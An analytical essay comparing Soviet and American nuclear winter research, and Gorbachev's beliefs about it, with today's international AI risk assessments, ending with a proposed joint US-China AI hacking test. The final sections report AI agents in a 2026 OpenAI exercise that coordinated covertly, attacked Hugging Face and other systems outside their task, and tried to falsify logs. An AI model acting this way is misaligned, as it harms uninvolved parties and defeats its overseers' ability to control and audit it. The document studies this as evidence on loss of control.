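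Ponomarev's instructions did not mention the climate, and only Golitsyn's paper dealt with it specifically. Aleksandrov presented his model three months later. The party had therefore decided what scientists should say about nuclear war before the first Soviet simulation of a nuclear winter, and the new theory suited its instructions well. This is a good explanation of why officials promoted the theory, but it does not show whether they believed it.

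Goure also compared what Soviet publishers printed for foreigners with what they printed at home. Some details of the conference went out only in English broadcasts. *Moscow News*, an English-language weekly, carried speeches in June, but the Academy's journal did not print them in Russian until September. In the English text, the physicist L. P. Feoktistov said that American bombs could burn all the forests in the Soviet Union and that the ash would cloud the sun for everyone on Earth. The Soviet mass media left this out at home. The Academy's journal removed the country's name but kept the scale of the destruction, saying that the bombs could burn 10 million square kilometers of forest, roughly as much as the Soviet Union had.

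According to Goure, officials did not want to tell Soviet citizens too plainly that their country might not survive. This reluctance long predated nuclear winter. In March 1954 Georgi Malenkov, the head of the government, said that a nuclear war would destroy world civilization. Rivals led by Nikita Khrushchev forced him to back down within weeks, and a party journal later complained that such talk made people less vigilant. Editors who followed that line would have softened the nuclear winter findings whether or not the leaders believed them.

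Coverage at home was also a little less restrained than this argument suggests. During the conference, Pravda reported that smoke and dust might make the atmosphere opaque, but that scientists were unsure by how much. According to a footnote in Goure's own report, Golitsyn predicted a cooling of "several dozen degrees" in the Russian text of his speech, but only much colder air in the English text. Few people outside science read the Academy's journal, which printed the Russian text, but its editors could easily have left the figure out.

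As of June 1985, Goure had found no sign that official support for the theory had affected Soviet weapons programs or civil defense. Soviet publications still insisted that the dire predictions were no reason to neglect civil defense. Weapons and civil defense programs are stronger evidence of what leaders believed than newspaper coverage, because missiles and shelters cost money. But the United States had not changed its missiles or shelters either, and Goure worked only from open sources. He acknowledged that it was hard to tell what the Soviet side really believed about the climate, and he could not rule out a secret research program.

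### What American intelligence knew

American intelligence agencies had tried to answer the same question six months earlier. The CIA coordinated its secret assessment, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy's intelligence staff. The government released most of it in 2010. The analysts relied mainly on scientists and diplomats who dealt with the Soviet side, and also used foreign press reports. They questioned a Soviet scientist who had recently defected and knew the people and institutes involved.

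These sources were good on the research but poor on the leadership, as the analysts said at the outset. They thought they understood the research fairly well, and they knew what Soviet leaders said in public but not their "private, personal perceptions". Yet two pages later they wrote that Soviet officials' public and private views differed widely. Their evidence was that Soviet scientists admitted uncertainties in private, so the claim really applied to the scientists.

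The analysts judged, much as Goure later did, that the Soviet research was borrowed almost entirely from American work, with modest advances in the three-dimensional model and its simulation of moving smoke. They also thought the Soviet group had documented its work badly and overstated its conclusions. They acknowledged in a footnote that a few Western scientists considered the work original and independent.

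They concluded that Moscow's main interest so far was political. It was running a large, well-coordinated campaign to persuade foreign scientists, in the hope that they would persuade their publics and governments that the United States needed fewer weapons. Between August and October 1984, Soviet foreign broadcasts and press releases discussed nuclear winter about once a week. Foreigners sometimes arrived at a conference to find that their Soviet hosts had already drafted its final report.

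The analysts based part of their argument on where the research was done. They took the choice of the Computing Center as a sign of political purpose, because Hydromet, the state weather service, had more experienced climate scientists and was the natural place for the work. But the CIA assessment also contains an innocent explanation. Aleksandrov had brought home two versions of an American climate model, and Hydromet had been unable to get one, so an official who sincerely wanted a quick answer in 1983 would have asked Aleksandrov too.

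### Briefings, generals and signs of concern

Velikhov, the chairman of the Committee of Soviet Scientists, claimed to have personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov, and Nikolai Ogarkov, a former chief of the General Staff. The CIA analysts believed that Soviet leaders had received briefings, and guessed that they expected a nuclear war to bring cold and darkness to some regions without ending life on Earth.

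The guess was sensible, but Velikhov had good reason to advertise his access, and a briefing shows only that a leader heard about the theory. The three men also had little time left to act on it. Ogarkov had already lost his post, Ustinov died that month, and Gromyko left the foreign ministry the following July, though he stayed in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

The assessment is not quite consistent about the armed forces. The analysts had noticed no significant military interest in nuclear winter, yet they believed Soviet planners were interested, since any planner would want to know how his own strikes might affect the weather at home. Soviet planners had a particular reason to ask, because the prevailing winds would bring smoke from America and Europe to the Soviet Union sooner than they would carry Soviet smoke to America.

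The remark at the Boston meeting in January 1985 about officers who wanted someone to model smaller wars gives this some support. It came seven weeks after the analysts stopped collecting information. Officers who dismissed the theory as pure propaganda would have had little reason to ask, and neither would officers who fully accepted the public line that practically any nuclear war would cause a global winter. If the secondhand report is accurate, the officers probably thought the danger might be real and wanted to know how large a war would set it off. This is thin evidence of Soviet military interest, but it is the best available.

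The CIA assessment also considers how real concern among Soviet leaders might show itself. The analysts named the first two of these signs explicitly and implied the third:

- much larger civil defense food reserves, because officials would have to plan for about a year of survival instead of about 30 days;
- a growing role for Hydromet in the research;
- high-level approval for experiments with large fires.

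The analysts had not observed any of these signs. Hydromet scientists did come to Boston in January, but the analysts had already predicted that Yuri Izrael, Hydromet's director, might push his people into the exchanges to compete for research money and prestige. The fire experiments were still dormant, and in June Goure found no change in Soviet civil defense.

The lack of fire experiments is weak evidence that Soviet leaders were indifferent to the findings, because money for such work was short in both countries. Food reserves would have been a better sign of what they believed, because a leader who expected a year without harvests could hardly ignore them.

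The CIA analysts did not expect Moscow to change its nuclear policy solely because of nuclear winter. They wrote that the science was not yet convincing and, more importantly, that Soviet leaders could see no response to it in American weapons programs. Three months later Weinberger told Congress that American policy was fundamentally sound as it stood, so each government was giving the other a reason not to change its policy.

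Soviet military doctrine was another obstacle. It emphasized massive preemptive strikes, which would be suicidal if the theory was right, even if the victim never fired back. The analysts thought officials who noticed this contradiction would demand a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet. They also expected Moscow to keep opposing substantial cuts in its larger land-based missiles. Less than two years later, Gorbachev offered to halve them. The Soviet leadership's views in 1984 are therefore a poor guide to the beliefs of Gorbachev, who made the later agreements.

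### Scientists with access

Gorbachev took advice from several of the scientists who had publicized nuclear winter. The physicist Frank von Hippel describes them in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013). He chaired the Federation of American Scientists and worked with these scientists for years, so his account is well informed and friendly.

The Committee of Soviet Scientists grew out of the May 1983 conference. Velikhov, a fusion physicist, led it with three deputies. Roald Sagdeev directed the Academy's Space Research Institute, Andrei Kokoshin was an engineer turned military historian, and Sergei Kapitsa presented a popular science program on television. Their American contacts did not know in 1983 and 1984 that Velikhov was among Gorbachev's advisers.

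The committee's first letter to the Federation was about missile defense. Reagan had just announced his program, and the Soviet scientists asked whether their American colleagues still thought such defenses were futile, as they had argued in the late 1960s. In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study that recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy of the American program. Gorbachev called missile defense "sheer fantasy" in an interview the next year, and most of the Soviet programs he had inherited ended over the following two years.

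Velikhov had a similar success with nuclear testing. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, and the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify the halt. Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group to set up seismometers around the Soviet test site in July 1986. Many Politburo members disliked the idea. When Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov told him that the Americans were already there.

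Kokoshin argued for armies that could defend their own territory but not easily invade anyone else's. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that six tank divisions would leave Eastern Europe and that the forces there would lose 5,000 tanks.

In each of these cases, von Hippel connects a scientist's advice to a decision by Gorbachev. He gives no such example for nuclear winter, which he mentions only because Kapitsa discussed the calculations on American television and pointed out that Byron wrote the poem "Darkness" in 1816, the year without a summer. In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, von Hippel (2026) later credits Gorbachev, Reagan and the protesting publics of the West, and does not mention nuclear winter.

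This omission is evidence against a large influence on Gorbachev. Von Hippel wanted to show that scientists had helped to end the Cold War, so he would probably have mentioned nuclear winter if his Soviet friends had told him it moved Gorbachev. But he was writing mostly about negotiations and specific proposals. A general fear of nuclear war could affect all of Gorbachev's decisions without appearing in an account of any one of them.

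### What Gorbachev said later

In an interview with the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov on August 23, 1994, Gorbachev recalled the day he took control of the nuclear "button". He said it had not felt dramatic because he already knew the country had accumulated so much destructive power that a thousandth of it could destroy all living things on Earth. He added, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" Zubok quotes the interview from a history of the Soviet atomic project.

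Gorbachev did not say which report he meant. If he had read it before he received the nuclear button in March 1985, it cannot have been SCOPE's, which came out that September. It may have been one of the Soviet papers. The CIA bibliography lists one by Golitsyn and Ginzburg that Velikhov's committee published in 1984.

The figure of a thousandth did not come from the climate studies. The two arsenals together held about 15,000 MT, so a thousandth would be 15 MT, but even the most alarming TTAPS case needed 100 MT. Gorbachev evidently remembered the general message but not the numbers.

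Gorbachev made a stronger claim in a September 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard for the online magazine Salon. He said that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to life on Earth, and that knowing this had been a great stimulus to act.

In the 1994 interview, Gorbachev said nuclear winter was one of the things that had kept him from being shocked by the button. By 2000 he was calling it a motive for disarmament. When he made this stronger claim, he had been out of power for nearly nine years and had founded an environmental organization. People often remember their motives as clearer and nobler than they were. The 1994 remark is more believable because he made it in passing and claimed less. It shows that he knew of the findings, if his memory was right, but not that they influenced any decision.

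Gorbachev's behavior also suggests a real horror of nuclear weapons. He recalled an exercise in which he had to order a retaliatory strike and refused to press the button "even for training purposes". Zubok thinks he felt something like moral revulsion once he understood his own responsibility. The predicted climate effects may have added to that feeling, but blast, burns and radiation would have been enough to cause it. Eduard Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, told Zubok in 1999 that leading scientists had warned of nuclear disaster and that disarmament had seemed mandatory. Shevardnadze does not mention the climate either in the passage Zubok quotes.

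### The reasons recorded at the time

The main steps toward disarmament give a rough check on these memories. The dates and terms come from Zubok and von Hippel:

| Date | Step | Reasons that appear in their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| August 1985 | Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests | Advice from scientists, appeal to Western opponents of the arms race |
| November 1985 | Joint statement with Reagan that a nuclear war cannot be won | A view the Politburo had shared since the 1970s |
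| January 1986 | Plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 | Domestic reform, and a search for new ideas after the Geneva summit |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit, with an offer to halve strategic missiles | Chernobyl, fear of a new arms race, missile defense |
| December 1987 | Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | Short flight time of American Pershing missiles, and a decision to stop waiting for a deal on missile defense |

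All these steps came after the first nuclear winter papers, so the timing allows for some influence. SCOPE published its assessment only four months before the January 1986 plan. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, and Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, gave Gorbachev that plan, and neither had any known interest in the climate. They and other arms control officials believed that the United States needed nuclear weapons more than the Soviet Union did, so they could support abolition even if they did not fear nuclear winter.

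Chernobyl probably helps explain Gorbachev's urgency before Reykjavik, but it cannot explain his plan, which he had announced three months before the reactor exploded. The cleanup required troops and resources on a scale that reminded officials of the Second World War. Shevardnadze later said that the disaster "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Soviet leaders could see Chernobyl's effects on their own territory, whereas climate models could only predict the effects of a nuclear war.

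Gorbachev's warnings to his colleagues before Reykjavik were mostly about the economy. He said the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race because it was "at the limit of our capabilities". In 1986 he mainly wanted to keep a continued arms race from absorbing money he could spend on domestic reform. Soviet specialists thought that countering the American missile defense would cost only about a tenth as much as building it, and the budget did not come under serious pressure until the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. Zubok is therefore more careful than those who take the warnings to mean that American spending forced Gorbachev to disarm.

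Missile defense gave Gorbachev another argument for abolishing nuclear weapons, but it also led to the failure of the Reykjavik summit, because he insisted that Reagan give up testing it in space. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate missile defense from the arms agreements, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued publicly that the American program would collapse by itself. Gorbachev agreed to separate them, and the INF Treaty followed ten months later.

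None of the Politburo notes that Zubok quotes mentions nuclear winter, but Gorbachev may have referred to it in other words. It therefore helps to ask which of his statements would make sense only if he had accepted the theory.

Soviet leaders had been saying for years that a nuclear war would destroy everyone, so that belief does not count as a change. Goure quotes Leonid Brezhnev as saying in 1974 that the existing weapons could destroy every living thing several times over, yet Brezhnev went on building more. The nuclear winter findings added two ideas that were more specific: a country could ruin itself by attacking even if nobody fired back, and a few hundred explosions over cities might be enough to cause a nuclear winter.

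Something like the first idea appears in a conversation Gorbachev had with Richard Nixon after Chernobyl. Gorbachev said that a weaker country could set off all its nuclear devices on its own territory, which would be suicide for that country and "a slow killing for the adversary". This reasoning is very close to that of nuclear winter, and the remark is the nearest thing to a trace of the theory in these records. But fallout is a simpler explanation, because it would also drift across borders and kill slowly, and Zubok presents the remark as a lesson from Chernobyl.

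The second idea had no visible effect on the treaties. The INF Treaty eliminated about 2,700 missiles when the two countries had roughly 60,000 warheads. The strategic arms treaty that Gorbachev signed in 1991 limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads. Both treaties left far more weapons than Sagan's threshold allowed. Gorbachev's 1986 plan would have gone below that threshold, but so would any plan to abolish nuclear weapons, whatever its motive.

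Gorbachev also told the Politburo after Reykjavik that it must do everything to make a retaliatory strike inevitable. If the nuclear winter theory was right, carrying out such a strike would make the catastrophe worse for the Soviet Union as well. He may have wanted the threat without ever intending to carry it out, and he was reassuring the generals at the time.

### Memories, records and propaganda

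For what Gorbachev argued and when, the records made at the time deserve more weight than the interviews. They are less reliable on what he privately felt, because he was trying to win over marshals, diplomats and party officials, who were more likely to respond to Pershing missiles and the cost of the arms race than to a climate model. In the interviews, he was also speaking to an audience that admired him for ending the Cold War.

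The written record also has large gaps. When Zubok wrote his essay, even the recommendations of Velikhov's commission on missile defense were still unavailable. A note to the Politburo about nuclear winter, or a General Staff study of it, could exist among papers that historians have not seen. Such a document from before January 1986, recommending fewer weapons because of nuclear winter, would make the case for influence much stronger. On the present evidence, nuclear winter probably reinforced a fear that Gorbachev already had, but there is no good evidence that it determined the timing or terms of any agreement.

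Soviet officials' use of the theory as propaganda is only weak evidence that they disbelieved it. Governments often publicize true things because they are useful, and a scientist can sincerely expect severe cooling while exaggerating how certain it is. Officials could also promote the same campaign while holding different beliefs. Ponomarev, who had told the scientists in 1983 to warn the world about nuclear war, complained privately about Gorbachev's "new thinking", the doctrine that security had to be mutual in the nuclear age. He said the Americans should change their thinking instead. He seems to have meant the warnings mainly for other countries.

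Other people in the same system took the ideas seriously, including some of the officials who had opened contacts with the West in order to influence it. According to Zubok, Soviet leaders set up the scientists' committee to widen their controlled contacts with Western opponents of nuclear weapons, and Western ideas about abolition reached the leadership through such channels. Georgi Shakhnazarov, a senior Central Committee official, defended the idea of shared security in print before Gorbachev came to power.

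The propaganda probably made the findings harder to believe. If Gromyko and Ustinov heard about nuclear winter from Velikhov, they heard it from the man in charge of promoting it abroad. They would have known that the official line left no room for doubt, and would have had no easy way to tell how much of the briefing was science.

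## How do today's shared AI risk assessments compare with the nuclear winter studies?

Today's shared assessments of AI risk involve about as many countries as ENUWAR did, but they include less original research. Two international panels review published research, a small group of scientists issues joint statements, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. Nobody has reported that American and Chinese teams in any of these efforts tested the same AI model and compared results. That would be the closest equivalent to what the climate modelers did in 1983 and 1984.

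### Two panels that review the evidence

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety and asked for a scientific report on advanced AI. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, told China Daily that the idea was to "build a shared evidence base" for decisions about the technology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarizes existing research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to make them safer. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work of more than 100 experts, and they had full control over the content.

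Governments take part through an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated one member. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel gave technical feedback only. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, as IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* explains. (IISD is the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian research organization.)

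IISD lists 28 countries on the panel, including China but not the United States. Adding Britain makes 29. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel*, which describes an earlier stage of the work, gives the number as 30, so the country that dropped out was almost certainly the United States. American researchers still contributed as individuals.

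At the United Nations the positions are nearly reversed. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The following February, it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended from more than 2,600 candidates, after three UN bodies reviewed the applications. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that China voted in favor, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States had requested a recorded vote because it objected to the panel's existence, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

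Americans sit on the panel anyway. Two of the nominees were from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. All members, including the Chinese ones, serve "in their personal capacity", Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Under the founding resolution, they are to summarize existing research every year. Their first report was ready for a UN meeting in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

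ENUWAR's organizers waited a year for Soviet participation, while the organizers of these two panels went ahead without Washington's support. That got the reports out faster, but no report has the backing of people both governments nominated. The Reagan administration, by contrast, did not have to vote on who sat on SCOPE's committee.

### Scientists who sign for themselves

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closer to the informal meetings of the 1980s. Bengio started them in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Meetings have taken place in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organizes the series, and an Oxford University institute co-hosted the London meeting.

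That meeting took place at the Royal Society from April 17 to 19, 2026, according to a Chinese-language notice from Tsinghua University. Over the three days, the participants drafted and signed a statement warning that, on current trends, people with minimal technical skill and no state backing would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes discussions and drafting, but no tests or calculations.

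The signers speak as individuals, though some are close to their governments. Yao, for example, is among the leaders of CnAISDA, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). CnAISDA is China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI in the late 2010s. Velikhov was in a similar position in 1983, though he had much more direct access to Soviet leaders.

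The nuclear winter modelers had results to argue over, such as Aleksandrov's figure for how much sunlight the smoke absorbed. The London scientists had no such results, and their joint statement gives readers much less to correct. Their forecast does have a deadline, so by the spring of 2027 anyone will be able to check whether it came true.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, says Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session.

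The two governments announced the arrangement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington on September 25. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Both accounts included plans for a channel for reporting AI incidents and another exchange in November.

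As of November 24, that exchange had not taken place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Five days later, Abiri (2026) wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next round was still due that month. United Daily News gave the date as November 27, but there is no confirmation yet that officials met that day.

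Neither government has named any scientists for the dialogue. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the incident channel. The most promising item for a shared assessment came in a November 10 speech by Bessent, who expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would need people who build tests, much as the 1984 Moscow meeting needed climate modelers and a fire specialist.

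### Old and new side by side

| Work | Who chooses the experts | Americans, and Soviets or Chinese | Who writes | New calculations or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENUWAR, 1982 to 1985 | A steering committee under SCOPE | Both, on the committee and as contributors | Mostly Western scientists | Some, especially on crops and food supplies |
| Modelers' exchanges, 1983 to 1985 | Institutes and meeting organizers | Both, as working scientists | Each group wrote its own papers | Yes, on separate climate models |
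| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Governments nominate the advisers; the chair leads the writers | A Chinese nominee but no American one; Americans as individuals | Independent experts under Bengio | No, it reviews existing evidence |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | Both, in a personal capacity | The 40 members | No, it reviews existing evidence |
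| IDAIS | The organizers | Both, as individuals | The participants | None reported |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Both, as officials | Each government issues its own account | None reported |

IDAIS has the most equal authorship, since Chinese and American participants drafted the text together. But a short statement is much easier to write together than two volumes of physics and biology. A fairer comparison for the London statement is ENUWAR's jointly signed foreword, though its signers had hundreds of pages of analysis to draw on.

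The Safety Report improves on ENUWAR in one respect, because its procedures require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Readers of SCOPE's volumes could not tell which experts had doubted which claims.

### What outsiders can check

The physics of nuclear winter was public, so modelers in Moscow and California could check each other's calculations. Outsiders can usually put questions to the most capable AI models, but the developers keep the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) and the training data private. A developer may also change a model between tests. Sometimes outsiders can't even ask questions. The American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public in 2026 to keep hackers from exploiting it, TAG24 reported. Reviewers who rely on published work have to get much of their information about such a model from its developer.

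The contrast is only partial, because nuclear winter researchers had to work without war plans and some test data. But governments held those secrets and could have released them, whereas today a government may not have the relevant information. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who follows China, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on which ones to report to each other.

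Company records may also need checking. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that act on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. An investigator relying only on those logs could have reached the wrong conclusion.

AI testing can also require secrecy that climate modeling did not. The nuclear winter modelers could trade drafts freely, because publishing a calculation does not change how smoke from a burning city behaves. But if researchers publish their AI test questions, a later model may learn the answers from its training data and score well without having the skill. Two teams of AI testers would therefore have to keep some of their material from each other and from the developers.

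Nuclear winter researchers could use climate models to turn an amount of soot into a fairly consistent estimate of cooling, but AI researchers have no accepted formula for turning a test score into a chance of catastrophe. An American and a Chinese team could agree exactly on how often a model succeeds at hacking and still disagree about how much danger this creates.

### From the Cray to the H200

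Aleksandrov ran his nuclear winter simulations on a slower Soviet computer, but he had practiced on an American Cray during an earlier visit to NCAR. A similar visit to use today's best AI chips would be much harder to arrange. In November 2026 Bessent said the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, adding restrictions on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

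The ban on supercomputers in Aleksandrov's last American visa applied to one visitor. The 2026 restrictions apply to the companies of a whole country.

They matter less for testing models than for building them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has

$$8 \times 141 = 1{,}128 \text{ gigabytes},$$

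which is just enough to run it. Training a model of that size takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. A Chinese laboratory with one or two licensed servers, or equivalent Chinese ones, could therefore run a useful set of tests on a large model whose weights are public. It would struggle with tests that need thousands of agents working for days, and it could not retrain the model from scratch to find out why it behaves as it does.

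The rules are a bigger obstacle to sharing a computer. Tsinghua University reported that a speaker at a meeting of Chinese and American scholars proposed "safe zones" where researchers from both countries could work together on AI safety. If such a zone had the best American chips, the Chinese researchers would probably need an exemption to use them. Using separate computers avoids this problem and makes the results more independent, since a fault in one team's machine or software would not affect the other team's results.

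### Where agreement could mislead again

Soviet and American climate modelers agreed partly because they used the same smoke estimates. Today's AI assessments also overlap. The Safety Report and the UN panel both review existing research, including the same company documents and public benchmarks. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and helped found IDAIS. If all three warn of the same danger, their warnings should not be counted as three independent findings, just as SCOPE and the 1988 UN study should not be counted as two.

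The exchange Bessent described could add to this. If American and Chinese testers teach each other their methods, both will probably get better at testing, but if they end up using the same test, its faults will affect both countries' results.

A little statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose two teams measure how often a model succeeds at some task. Each result contains an error that both teams share, with a typical size of $s$, and a separate error of each team's own, with a typical size of $e$. The typical error of their average is

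$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{e^2}{2}}.$$

If the shared error is 10 percentage points and each team's separate error is 5, a single team is typically off by 11.2 points. Averaging in a second team's result reduces this only to 10.6. If the whole 11.2 points came from separate errors, a second team would reduce it to 7.9. In the first case, the two teams' results would typically differ by only about 7 points, so they would look reassuringly close even though both were off by more than that.

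For one result to confirm another, the teams should share the model and the exact question, but as little else as possible. They need their own test tasks, software for running the model, and scoring. The scoring is easy to overlook, but many testers use an AI model to grade the answers, and if both teams used the same grader, its mistakes would appear in both results.

### A worked test

Joint testing could start most easily with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. Governments have already tried parts of this. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes jointly tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. China did not belong to their network. American government researchers have also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek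 on their own. They reported that standard tricks for getting around safety training drew harmful answers 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models. Chinese readers have reason to distrust an American agency that finds American models safer. A Chinese team's own test would be more persuasive to them, and a similar figure from that test would also be stronger evidence for everyone else.

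A joint test could ask how often an open-weight model, working alone, can break into a practice computer network that would take a skilled person about four hours. Hacking is a suitable subject because success is fairly easy to define and sealed practice networks keep the experiment from harming anyone. One team is American and the other Chinese. They might come from CnAISDA and its American counterpart, or from universities if the governments prefer some distance. They would proceed as follows:

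1. Both teams download the same model and compare a digital fingerprint of the files, which would differ if even one weight had changed. They agree on what counts as a break-in, how long the model may work and how much computing it may use.
2. Each team builds 200 practice networks without seeing the other's. Neither copies tasks from public hacking competitions, since both might choose the same ones and the model may have seen the solutions in training. Each team times its own human experts.
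3. Each team tries out a few extra tasks first and adjusts the difficulty. If the model solved nearly everything, the teams would agree whatever their tests were like, as happened with peak cooling in the early climate models.
4. A third party that both accept, perhaps an institute in Singapore, gives each team two unlabeled copies of the model. One is the original and the other is a copy that the third party has deliberately made worse at hacking. A team whose test can't tell them apart has a test that is too insensitive to confirm anything.
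5. Each team deposits its results and its full method with the third party before seeing the other's.
6. The teams then exchange half of their tasks and run them again. They keep the other half secret for use on future models.

Suppose the American team reports a success rate of 46 percent for the original model and the Chinese team reports 41. With 200 tasks each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 10 points, so the results agree. If the Chinese team reports 20 percent instead, the gap is 26 points with a margin of about 9, and luck can't explain it. The exchange of tasks in the last step then helps to find the cause. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

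| | American tasks | Chinese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| American team runs the model | 46% | 22% |
| Chinese team runs the model | 44% | 20% |

Here the teams get nearly the same score on each set of tasks, so the way they run the model makes little difference. The Chinese tasks are harder, and the teams should compare how they timed their human experts. If the American team had scored about 45 percent on both sets and the Chinese team about 20 percent on both, the difference would come from the software and instructions each team gave the model. The higher score would then probably be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

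Closed models are harder to test jointly. The developer would have to run both teams' tasks on a copy it promised not to change, perhaps with the third party watching, and would see the tasks while running them. An American developer would also have to give Chinese testers access to its most valuable product, or at least to the model's answers. American companies are unlikely to agree to this unless their government asks them to, and Chinese companies would have similar worries about American testers. Testing an open-weight model requires none of this, so the two sides could do it without waiting for the companies or a new treaty.

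## Could a shared AI assessment change what rival leaders believe?

A shared assessment could perhaps convince American and Chinese leaders of one narrow point, that a country which loses control of its own AI system may be among the first to suffer. Each could act on that belief without trusting the other. But it is a weaker reason for restraint than nuclear winter was, because a country that holds back can still suffer from its rival's system. By November 2026 both governments were saying that people must stay in control of AI, but neither had announced that it would slow down.

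### The argument from self-interest

Deterrence relies on a leader's fear of the enemy's missiles. Nuclear winter added a danger from the leader's own missiles, because smoke from a large attack on cities could ruin the attacker's harvests even if the victim never fired back. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, Robock and Toon warned in a New York Times op-ed that even a small war in one part of the world could bring starvation and mass deaths.

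An AI system that escaped its developer's control might hurt the country that built it in much the same way, whatever that country's rivals did. If so, caution would be in each side's own interest. No published work seems to draw this argument from the nuclear winter case, so it is an inference from the record. It needs five premises:

1. Developers can lose control of a powerful AI system.
2. The harm would reach the country that built the system and could outweigh what that country had gained from it.
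3. Leaders do not already believe this, or give it little weight.
4. They would believe it more readily from a joint assessment than from their own experts or their rival's.
5. Once they believed it, they would choose restraint over other remedies.

There is now good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of AI systems. The evidence that this could badly hurt a whole country is much weaker, and the evidence that leaders who believed in this danger would show restraint is the weakest.

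### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of a fault in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assignments. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway.

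These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days in July and August.

The incident is very direct evidence for the first premise, because a leading developer lost control of its agents for several days in a test it had set up itself. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that laboratories could no longer guarantee they could contain such agents, and reported that researchers thought tighter security alone would not prevent a repeat.

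OpenAI, which built the agents, was also among the victims. Redwood Research (2026) notes that the company described a compromise of its own infrastructure, which continued after the period the investigators examined. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government portal, and other laboratories reported similar incidents.

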